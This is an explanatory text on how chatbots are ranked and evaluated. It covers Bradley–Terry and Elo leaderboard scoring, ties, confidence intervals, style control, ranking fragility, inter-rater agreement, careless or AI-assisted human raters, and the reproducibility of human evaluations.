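Birch won 360 of its 500 votes (72%) and Ash won 90 of its 135 (67%), so a ranking by raw win rate would put Birch first. But Ash beat Birch head to head and did better than Birch against Cedar. Birch has the higher win rate only because four fifths of its votes were against the weakest chatbot.

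The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account. It assumes that the chance of one chatbot beating another depends only on the difference between their strength scores, written s:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

To fit the model, a program starts with any set of scores and calculates how probable each vote would be under them. It then adjusts the scores until the votes as a whole are as probable as possible. With these final scores, the formula predicts exactly the number of wins each chatbot actually had.

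Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. Ash's odds against Birch are 3 to 2 and Birch's odds against Cedar are 4 to 1, so Ash's odds against Cedar should be 6 to 1. The 30–5 result matches this exactly, so scores of 0 for Cedar, ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for Birch and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for Ash fit all three results.

Leaderboards usually convert such scores to the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players know. Multiplying by 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174, and setting Cedar at 1000 gives Birch 1241 and Ash 1311. On this scale, the formula becomes:

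Win probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Ash's 70-point lead over Birch gives 60%, as it should. Only the differences between scores matter, so the starting level is arbitrary. Scale AI, which sells AI training data, has a rival leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) sets Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1000 and scores every other model relative to it.

Real votes never fit a set of scores perfectly. Suppose Ash had beaten Cedar 25–10 instead of 30–5, with the other results unchanged. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the program finds the closest fit. That fit gives Ash a 56% chance of beating Birch and shrinks Ash's lead over Birch from 70 points to 42. Five changed votes between Ash and Cedar, a much weaker chatbot, reduce that lead because the model uses every result as indirect evidence about every pair.

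Arena first used the online form of Elo, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. This suits chess, where players improve and recent games should count for more, but a fixed version of a chatbot doesn't improve over time. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues announced a switch to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes together and gave them much more stable ratings.

### What to do with ties

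The formula doesn't allow for ties, although Arena's voters can choose "tie" or "both are bad". Arena and Scale AI count a win as one point and a tie as half a point for each side, so the "win probability" for a pair is a share of points.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model makes rating gaps smaller than leaving ties out. If Ash beats Birch 40 times, loses 20 times and ties 40 times, the half-win rule gives Ash a score of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Leaving out the ties would give Ash 67% and a lead of 120 points. Ash ranks first either way, but readers need to know how ties were counted to interpret the size of its lead.

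A third method, which the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, gives ties a parameter of their own. With d as the difference between two scores, wins, ties and losses occur in the ratio

e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

where a larger ν means more ties. In the example, e^d is 2 and ν is about 1.41. This keeps "voters find these two hard to separate" apart from "voters think these two are equally strong", which half wins run together.

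These methods measure only how chatbots compare with each other, not how good their replies are. A vote of "both are bad" changes the scores exactly as much as an ordinary tie. If every chatbot became twice as helpful and voters kept preferring the same ones, the scores would stay the same.

### A seven-point lead

The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. A week later, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the scores with their margins of error. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527±10, and its Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1520±5. The table converts some of the gaps between scores into expected shares of the vote.

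| Leader compared with | Gap in points | Leader's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 26 | 53.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model | 222 | 78.2% |

The difference between first and second place is one extra win in a hundred votes, and between first and tenth it is fewer than four. A user who tried both models for an afternoon would have almost no chance of noticing such a gap from the overall quality of the replies alone. The top-ranked model would also lose about one vote in five to a model small enough to run on a good laptop.

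The figures after the ± sign are confidence intervals, which allow for sampling noise. Another batch of votes from the same kind of visitors, on the same kind of prompts, would give slightly different scores. Argon's interval is half as wide as Carbon's because Argon had 28,856 votes and Carbon, which was newer, had 4,255. Intervals are much wider when there are very few votes. On one of the site's smaller text leaderboards, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-place model scored 1503±47 from 179 votes.

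If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference between Carbon and Argon is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Carbon's lead is therefore 7±11 points, which corresponds to an expected share between 49.4% and 52.6%, so Argon could easily be the better of the two.

Arena shows this uncertainty by giving each model a rank spread as well as a rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In late November, Carbon's spread was 1 to 4, and the models in second, third and fourth place could also each have been first.

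This is a cautious rule, because two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the scores is larger than its margin of error. For example, the intervals for Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, in fourth place, overlap by three points, but their scores differ by 8 points, just more than the 7.8-point margin of error for that difference.

Arena used to compute the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the votes, refitting the model to each and measuring how much the scores vary. In July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site replaced this with a formula that gives nearly the same answer much faster. It also began to give less weight to very common pairings so that popular models wouldn't dominate the fit. This widened the intervals, and more models tied.

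No formula of this kind can allow for unrepresentative or biased votes. If Arena's visitors ask for more computer code than other people do, collecting ten times as many votes from them will narrow the interval without making the score more representative. More votes also won't correct the score if visitors judge too quickly, or if a developer has privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best.

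A model's score can also shift because the mix of prompts changes. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from visitors who had been chatting with a single model. For 10% of these visitors, it turned the conversation into a comparison between two randomly chosen models. Their requests were longer, harder and more often about code. A model that is good at such requests may have gained points that month without any change to the model itself.

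Arena removes some votes before fitting the model. It drops most copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tried to find out a model's name, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, it has also dropped votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary. These filters target careless or spoiled votes, but they can't make the remaining voters typical of chatbot users.

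### Separating style from the rest

Voters may also reward things the researcher would rather not measure, such as the neat layout of Reply A's weekend plan. In August 2024, Arena's founders tried to estimate how much such features contribute to a chatbot's score. They had noticed that the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, while Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested.

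Their method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes, adds the style of the two replies to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + ...))

Each z measures how much the two replies differ in one feature, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. The program estimates the coefficients and the chatbots' scores together. If longer replies tend to win whichever chatbot wrote them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage, so writing longer replies no longer raises a chatbot's score.

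LMSYS used four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two replies by their total. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens (pieces of words) therefore differ by only 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. It then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
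|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than any other feature. If the rescaling gave each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally strong chatbot's would win about 56% of the time. The extra length is worth 43 points, several times the current lead of first place over second. Lists seem to matter much more when length is left out, mostly because long replies tend to contain more lists.

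The rankings changed a good deal for some models and not at all for others:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. The announcement also named Llama 3.1 405B as a model that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

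One objection is that style is part of quality. A heading for each day makes a weekend plan easier to use, and a user who prefers it isn't making a mistake. LMSYS largely agreed, writing that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". It presented style control as a way to separate the two effects, and conceded that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation.

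Showing both rankings answers the objection about layout better than the one about length, because a longer reply may contain more useful information. LMSYS gave the example of a reply that explains its reasoning step by step, which is longer and often better. The regression estimates how strongly length is associated with winning, but it doesn't separate the effect of padding from the effect of content, so it may underrate a thorough chatbot. Experiments that randomly varied the length of the same answer could separate the two, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

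Even after style control, a chatbot's score reflects more than substance, because flattery, jokes and enthusiasm still affect it unless somebody adds them to the regression. In 2025, Arena added two more features, the number of emojis and the tone of the reply, which a Gemini model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose replies were more subdued, rose.

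Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative, and even very negative replies beat them in 54% of votes. Arena attributes this to some visitors asking a chatbot to insult them for fun and preferring one that does it properly. This is a good reason to be careful with the adjustment, since users in those conversations had asked for the harsh tone.

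Style control can change which model ranks first. On Scale AI's leaderboard, where people compare two replies during their ordinary chats, a reply 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without controls and fourth with them, while GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first. Scale AI also controlled for loading time, because people slightly preferred replies that took longer to appear. It suspects they took the delay as a sign of careful thought.

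Arena still uses style control for ordinary chat. For chatbots that search the web, it returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Arena also uses the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to style. In the comparisons it added in May 2026, voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, so Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias. Arena gives the ease of adding such features as one reason for choosing Bradley–Terry.

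### Two versions of one chatbot

All this assumes that a single score per chatbot is enough to predict the result of every pairing. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024.

They expected it to fail for closely related models, for a reason economists have known since 1960. Suppose two versions of one chatbot write almost the same weekend plan, but the older version suggests the steakhouse and the newer one the vegetarian café. Nearly everyone who remembers the woman's diet votes for the newer version, because the plans differ in little else. When the newer version is compared with a chatbot that writes very differently, voters also weigh differences in length, humour and layout, so the same improvement decides fewer votes.

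To measure this, the researchers put a multiplier k into the formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−k(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The multiplier k was set at 1 for unrelated models. Estimated without ties, it was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

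The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties, but their results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

Related models also tied more often, in 43% to 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. So voters either saw no difference between two related models or had an unusually clear preference. This matters less when ties count as half wins, as they do in Arena. When Bakshi and colleagues counted them that way, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

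A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these were clearly different from 1, but none was very certain on its own. The general pattern seems solid, but its size in today's models is less certain.

The failure hardly matters to most leaderboard readers, because correcting it barely changes the ranking. It matters more to a company deciding whether its new version is better than the old one. The gap between the two scores tends to understate the difference users see when they compare the versions directly, so the company would do better to look at the votes from those comparisons.

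### Voters with different tastes

A single score also hides disagreement between voters. Suppose 60% of voters like brief replies and choose a terse chatbot over a chatty one 80% of the time, while the other 40% choose the terse one only 20% of the time. The terse chatbot wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of votes, which gives it a rating lead of 42 points. Both groups have strong preferences, but the small lead makes the preference look mild.

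If the site then attracted more people who like to chat, and the two groups swapped sizes, the chatty chatbot would lead by 42 points although neither chatbot had changed. With enough votes, the confidence intervals would be narrow both before and after the swap. The HUMAINE study found that different age groups did rank chatbots differently.

Differences in voters' tastes might explain part of what Bakshi and colleagues found. Two versions of one chatbot probably share most of the habits that divide voters, such as being terse, so a vote between them depends less on who the voter is. The researchers note that they can't separate this explanation from their own using Arena's data.

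### How few votes can change first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first. In a set of Arena votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to move first place from the 1106 preview of GPT-4 to the later 0125 preview.

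In each vote, the later version had lost to a far weaker model, not to the earlier version. One visitor asked how to make a Python package that others could install and preferred Vicuna-13B's answer. The other, a student looking for C++ projects to put on a CV, preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The Bradley–Terry model does not use the prompt or the replies, so these votes counted as much as any others, whether the weaker model had answered better or the visitor had clicked carelessly.

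Upsets like these have a large effect because of how the model is fitted. If a chatbot with a 95% chance of winning a vote loses, it falls 0.95 wins short of the model's prediction. If it loses to an equal opponent, it falls only 0.5 short. Ash's five extra losses to Cedar cut its lead over Birch for much the same reason.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the exercise on seven sets of comparisons, two of them from sport. On 57,477 Arena votes, removing five or reversing three changed the leader. Their method picks votes by estimated influence rather than trying every combination, so fewer might be enough. In 109,892 basketball results, removing 24 changed the top team. MT-Bench has only 3,355 human judgements, but they had to remove 92 of them, or 2.7%, to change the leader.

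These results are less alarming than they sound. When two models are nearly tied, a small change can swap them, and a confidence interval would already show that their order is uncertain. The researchers also deliberately chose the most influential votes. When they changed votes at random, the overall ranking barely changed.

A stricter test is whether changing a few votes can place one model clearly above another, with no overlap between their confidence intervals. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tried this at the boundary between two neighbouring ranks, and it took about 13 times as many changes on average. In several of the data sets, that was still less than 5% of the votes.

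## How far raters agree

Almost every Arena vote concerns a different pair of replies, so the votes can't show whether two people would judge the same replies alike. Researchers who recruit their own raters can test this by giving several of them the same dialogues and counting how often they agree. High agreement can be misleading, because barely attentive raters can also agree most of the time.

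### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies and label each one "irrelevant" or not. Both label the same 10 replies irrelevant and the same 80 not irrelevant. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater labeling a different five irrelevant. They agree on 90% of the replies.

Each rater said yes to 15 replies and no to 85. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would say yes to a given reply with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and both would say no with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. They would therefore agree on 74.5% of the replies by chance.

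Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict. The table compares three pairs of raters, and each pair agreed on 90 out of 100 replies.

| Both say yes | Both say no | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
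|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 and 5 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 and 5 | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 90 | 5 and 5 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The raters in the last row never flagged the same reply, but a paper that reported only the percentage would make them look as reliable as the others.

Researchers in language technology often treat a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 as good enough. A fixed threshold is harder to meet for rare faults, though, because each disagreement lowers kappa more. Ten disagreements lowered it by 0.20 in the first row and by 0.39 in the second. Good chatbots seldom write irrelevant replies, so even careful raters can easily get a low kappa when judging relevance. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa lets readers see how often the raters disagreed and how rare the fault was.

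In its basic form, kappa compares two raters and treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, copes with gaps where someone skipped a reply, and can count near misses as less serious. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement comes from pairing scores at random from all the scores given. On a rating scale, researchers often square the gap between two scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. For the yes-or-no example, alpha is also about 0.61.

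The same problem occurs in real ratings. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared three English teachers with workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The teachers scored 200 short stories by GPT-2, an early language model, from 1 to 5. All three gave the same grammar score to 24.5% of the stories and the same relevance score to 25.5%, but alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. Nearly all the grammar scores were close to the top of the scale, so identical scores were likely by chance. The low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the teachers were bad at judging grammar, since the stories differed little in grammar.

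### Why raters disagree

Disagreements between raters can need different remedies even when they lower kappa in the same way. Suppose raters are judging the weekend plans for the vegetarian who is moving house. One gives Reply A full marks for coherence because he skimmed past the remark about her diet. Another read the remark, but the instructions didn't say whether forgetting what a user said counts as incoherence. Two more read everything carefully but differ over whether the joke about the neighbours is funny.

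Researchers can reduce careless work by testing raters, limiting how much each one does, and discarding ratings made too quickly to be genuine. They can fix unclear instructions with better definitions, worked examples and practice, which is how the ABC-Eval team raised agreement on its labels. Differences of taste aren't errors, and training raters to agree on what is funny would only teach them the researcher's sense of humour. It is better to report the split and to recruit people who resemble the chatbot's users.

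Raters often have to talk to find out why they disagree. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers meet to discuss the 60 stories on which they differed most. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one teacher's new score differed from their old one because of an honest mistake. Some other disagreements came from the instructions. One teacher marked slang down as bad grammar, while the other marked it up because it suited the story. After talking, they agreed on 80% of the stories and attributed the remaining differences to one of them being stricter. Some of that agreement may just be one teacher giving way to the other. The researchers left likability out of the meeting because they considered it a matter of taste.

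Averaging over raters reduces random error if they judge independently. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point around the true value, the average of 25 raters has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √25, or 0.2 points. Averaging is also valid for matters of taste if the raters are a fair sample and the researcher wants to know how much people like something on average. But the average doesn't show how much raters disagree, because five 5s and five 1s give the same 3 as ten 3s.

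With unclear instructions, averaging goes wrong. If half the raters take "coherent" to include remembering the user's diet and half don't, the average mixes the answers to two questions, and more raters only make the mixture more precise. Careless raters do damage too, even when they click at random. Random clicks on a five-point scale give every chatbot an average of 3, so they shrink the gaps between chatbots:

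Observed gap = (1 − share of random clickers) × real gap

If 40% of ratings are random, a real gap of 0.5 points between two chatbots shows up as 0.3. Their order stays the same, but detecting it takes many more ratings.

### Catching careless raters with a broken chatbot

To check for careless raters, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, used a deliberately broken chatbot. If they had checked whether raters gave a high score to a reply known to be good, a worker who scores everything highly would have passed. The chatbot picked its replies at random from old dialogues and replaced some of their words with words from other dialogues. When one user said they didn't like travelling, it answered, "I teach meet you, sorryy elementary school."

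Each worker talked to six chatbots, one of them broken, without knowing which was which. They wrote at least ten messages to each, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun. Ji and colleagues kept only the workers who scored the broken chatbot significantly lower than the other five. This checks each worker against their own scores, so it doesn't exclude anyone for having unusual taste.

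| Run | Workers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Workers choose the topic | 249 | 30.5% |
| Same experiment repeated | 248 | 44.0% |
| Researchers set the topic | 248 | 31.0% |

Rejected workers spent slightly longer on each dialogue than accepted ones in all three runs, so a minimum time would not have caught them. When two accepted workers had judged the same set of chatbots, their scores most often correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. For rejected workers, the correlations were close to random.

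To adjust for some workers rating more strictly than others, the researchers subtracted each worker's average from that worker's scores and divided the result by the worker's standard deviation. The ten chatbots' overall scores in the first two runs then had a correlation of 0.969. Without the adjustment the correlation was 0.959, so differences in strictness had little effect on agreement between the runs once so many people had rated each chatbot.

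That correlation is impressive, but it overstates the method's reliability because the ten chatbots varied widely in quality. The same chatbot came first in both runs, but another moved from sixth to fourth, and one fell from eighth to last. When the researchers tested each pair of chatbots for a significant difference, the results of the two runs matched for 82% of the pairs.

The check also shows only that a worker can tell conversation from gibberish. Someone who passes it may still be unable to tell which of two good chatbots is better. It could also unfairly exclude careful workers. The working chatbots were poor by today's standards (even the best averaged about 52 out of 100), and a worker who found all six hopeless would have failed.

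### When each group makes its own rules

Ji's workers answered the same seven questions in both runs, so the correlation of 0.969 can't show what would have happened if another laboratory had written different questions or explained them differently. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Common Law Annotations*.

Twelve researchers worked in six pairs, and the pairs did not consult one another. All received the same one-line definitions of three qualities: appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The partners in each pair separately rated 50 chatbot replies from 1 to 5, then held a half-hour call to settle their disagreements. Each pair repeated this for several rounds and wrote up its rules for other raters. The title compares these rules to common law, which judges build from precedents and which differs from country to country.

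Two of the pairs rated the same 50 replies again after each call, and both reached the target, an average kappa of 0.7. But raters in these two pairs agreed less across pairs than within them, especially on information content. One pair had decided that informative meant specific, while the other looked at a reply's length and whether it was true. The remaining four pairs rated new replies after each call and never reached 0.7.

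Those four pairs also differed in how they judged humanlikeness. Pairs 3 and 6 considered only the reply itself, so one that copied the user's last message word for word could score well, while pairs 4 and 5 marked such a reply down. The table gives some average scores under each pair's rules, with ranks among ten sources of replies, one of them human.

| | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
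| GPT-3, appropriateness | 4.75 (1st) | 4.54 (1st) | 4.49 (1st) | 4.56 (1st) |
| GPT-3, information content | 2.77 (joint last) | 4.31 (1st) | 4.20 (4th) | 2.56 (9th) |
| BlenderBot 2 (larger version), humanlikeness | 4.61 | 2.42 | 3.16 | 4.79 |

GPT-3 was the most informative of the ten under one pair's rules and almost the least informative under another's. The two pairs used the same name for different measures, so neither made a mistake. Howcroft and colleagues had found the same inconsistency in published papers. High agreement within a pair doesn't show whether other pairs are measuring the same thing, because both members follow the same rule. The pairs agreed with each other much more on appropriateness, probably because they all took it to mean that a reply makes sense in the conversation.

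Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to online workers. For the two pairs who had reached the target, they kept only workers who agreed with the researchers at 0.7 or more in a short trial. On the main task, these workers agreed with one another at just 0.09 and 0.20 on information content, so a good trial score evidently did not ensure later agreement.

The researchers deliberately kept the starting definitions vague, and all twelve raters co-wrote the paper. The pairs would presumably have agreed more closely with fuller definitions. But many published evaluations don't define their terms, so the vagueness was fairly realistic.

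### Online workers and English teachers

Karpinska and colleagues found low agreement, among other problems, with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace. They had three workers rate each of 400 stories, 200 written by people on Reddit and 200 by GPT-2. They ran the task with the human stories on three different days, using new workers each time.

| | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
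|---|---|---|
| **Coherence** | | |
| Workers, one kind of story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 |
| **Relevance to the prompt** | | |
| Workers, one kind of story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both kinds side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 3.82 | 2.54 |

On some days, workers who saw human and GPT-2 stories separately gave them nearly the same scores, although the GPT-2 stories often strayed from the prompt within a paragraph. The researchers suspect that people who read only incoherent stories rate them more generously. Seeing both stories together gave workers a basis for comparison.

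The teachers told the human stories from GPT-2's without that help. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most workers rated only one or two. Even the teachers' alpha for coherence was just 0.14 for the human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's. Their individual scores were noisy, but their averages over 200 stories clearly separated the human stories from GPT-2's.

Many workers also can't have read the stories. Amazon's timer recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one of them, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human-written stories. Excluding every worker with a median below 40 seconds removed about 42% of the ratings. On the worst day, it also raised the human-written stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' score.

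Timing did not help identify careless workers in Ji's experiment, because they had to hold a live conversation, which took several minutes whether they cared or not. It is a much better check on people paid to read rather than converse.

### Repeating published evaluations

Another team should be able to repeat a reliable evaluation and get similar results. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) set out to organise such repeats but could hardly start. They searched two leading venues for language research and found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They set aside 61, including those that would cost too much to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors.

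Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. About half didn't even give the total number of raters. The team wrote to each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Often the student who had done the work had left and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with full details of 20 experiments from 15 papers. They chose six to repeat, then found flaws in five.

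Only one of the 20 experiments was about dialogue, so the figures describe human evaluation of computer-written text in general. Still, there is little reason to think chatbot researchers kept better records.

The organisers then relaxed their rules, filling in missing details themselves where necessary, and other laboratories began to repeat the experiments. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports that some results held up extremely well. In one experiment, seven raters had picked the best and worst of four summaries, and a new group of seven gave almost identical results.

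In another experiment, five raters scored the readability of questions and answers for children. The new raters were much stricter, and one program's average fell from 4.71 to 3.85. But all three sources of text, including the human one, ranked in the same order as before. An average of 4.71 therefore means little outside its own study, even when the ranking is sound.

Other rankings changed when the evaluations were repeated. In one test, six raters scored from 0 to 100 how well rewritten sentences kept the original meaning. The method that first ranked highest, with 90.3, ranked last in the repeat, with 45.8, and only 6 of the 15 pairwise orderings stayed the same. In another experiment, two raters checked scientific definitions for errors. The repeat kept one of the three pairwise orderings or none, depending on how the errors were counted.

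In 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that results tended to repeat better with more raters, simpler tasks, fewer possible answers, and comparisons instead of separate scores. These features often occur together, so the data can't show which one matters most. Ji's success with a 0-to-100 scale suggests that such a scale can still give repeatable results, at least with well over a hundred screened workers instead of six. But small panels have been common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites an earlier count in which 39% of papers used one to five raters.

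### Raters who ask a chatbot

Online ratings have been harder to trust since 2022 because paid raters can ask a chatbot which of two replies is better. When they do, the study records a language model's opinion as a person's. Measuring agreement won't reveal this, and agreement may even rise, since two raters who ask the same chatbot the same question will probably get the same answer.

The best evidence on how often participants use AI to complete online studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They persuaded 408 people who worked on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to share their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed studies. They then used a language model to find conversations in which ChatGPT had helped with a study. On 100 submissions that people also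 checked, agreement between the model and the human checkers had a kappa of 0.76.

About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but the workers used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and that rate didn't rise over more than three years. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT for only about 5% or 6% of what they submitted.

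At that rate, the damage to a large study is small. If 1% of the ratings on a five-point scale were wrong by the full 4 points, the average would move by 0.04. However, Sehgal and colleagues could see only ChatGPT use, and about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. The workers also knew they were sharing their records, although those who declined to share their study records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

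Raters may use AI far more on some platforms than on others. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed a total of 250 people and found signs of AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The surveys were small, and people are more likely to use AI for some kinds of question than others, so neither figure should be applied to every rating task. But the gap is large enough to matter, especially because a lot of older chatbot research used Mechanical Turk.

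Existing safeguards do little to detect AI use in ratings. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal's data involved choices, scores or exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector checks only written answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 whose instructions clearly forbade AI. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text but little about someone who only clicks "A is better". They also found that measures that reduced AI use didn't necessarily improve the data.

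Fully automated respondents are a separate problem. They make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, according to research that Sehgal and colleagues cite, but the usual attention checks no longer stop them. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Westwood in which a fairly simple AI respondent passed 99.8% of such checks.

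Newer checks rely on moving images. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test from March 2026 in which 98% of people on Prolific passed a video check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 people read a value hidden in a moving display, taking about 11 seconds on average. These checks take honest raters little time, but newer agents may already do better than 17%. A video check also can't stop a real person from watching the clip and then asking a chatbot which reply to prefer. Ji's broken chatbot wouldn't catch that person either, since any current language model can recognise gibberish. Sehgal and colleagues suggest tracking each worker's record across many studies, which makes sense because so few people account for most of the cheating.

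## How raters' backgrounds, expectations and habits shape verdicts

Raters' age, job and past experience with chatbots affect their verdicts, even when they pay attention and do their own work. Recruiting more people of the same kind doesn't average out these influences.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared different groups' preferences in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to judge 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. The company sells access to carefully chosen raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. The team has released its data, so others can check the results.

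Each participant picked a topic and wrote to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they compared the models on five criteria: task performance, style, conversational flow, trustworthiness and safety, and overall quality. They could declare a tie on any criterion. Both models always received the same messages, which keeps the comparison controlled but can make later turns awkward. When a user answers one model's question, the other model receives the answer too, even if it didn't ask the question.

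The researchers then ranked the models separately for each group and measured how far each model's rank differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it came fifth in the US and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among the older group in both countries.

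Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a few votes could have moved one of them several places. But all 22 groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so chance would have affected the political and ethnic rankings too, and those moved only about half as much as the age rankings. The effect of age is therefore probably real, while a good part of the other two shifts could be noise. It is less clear why age matters. Older people may want different things from a chatbot or have less practice with one. They may also have picked different topics, which some models may handle better than others.

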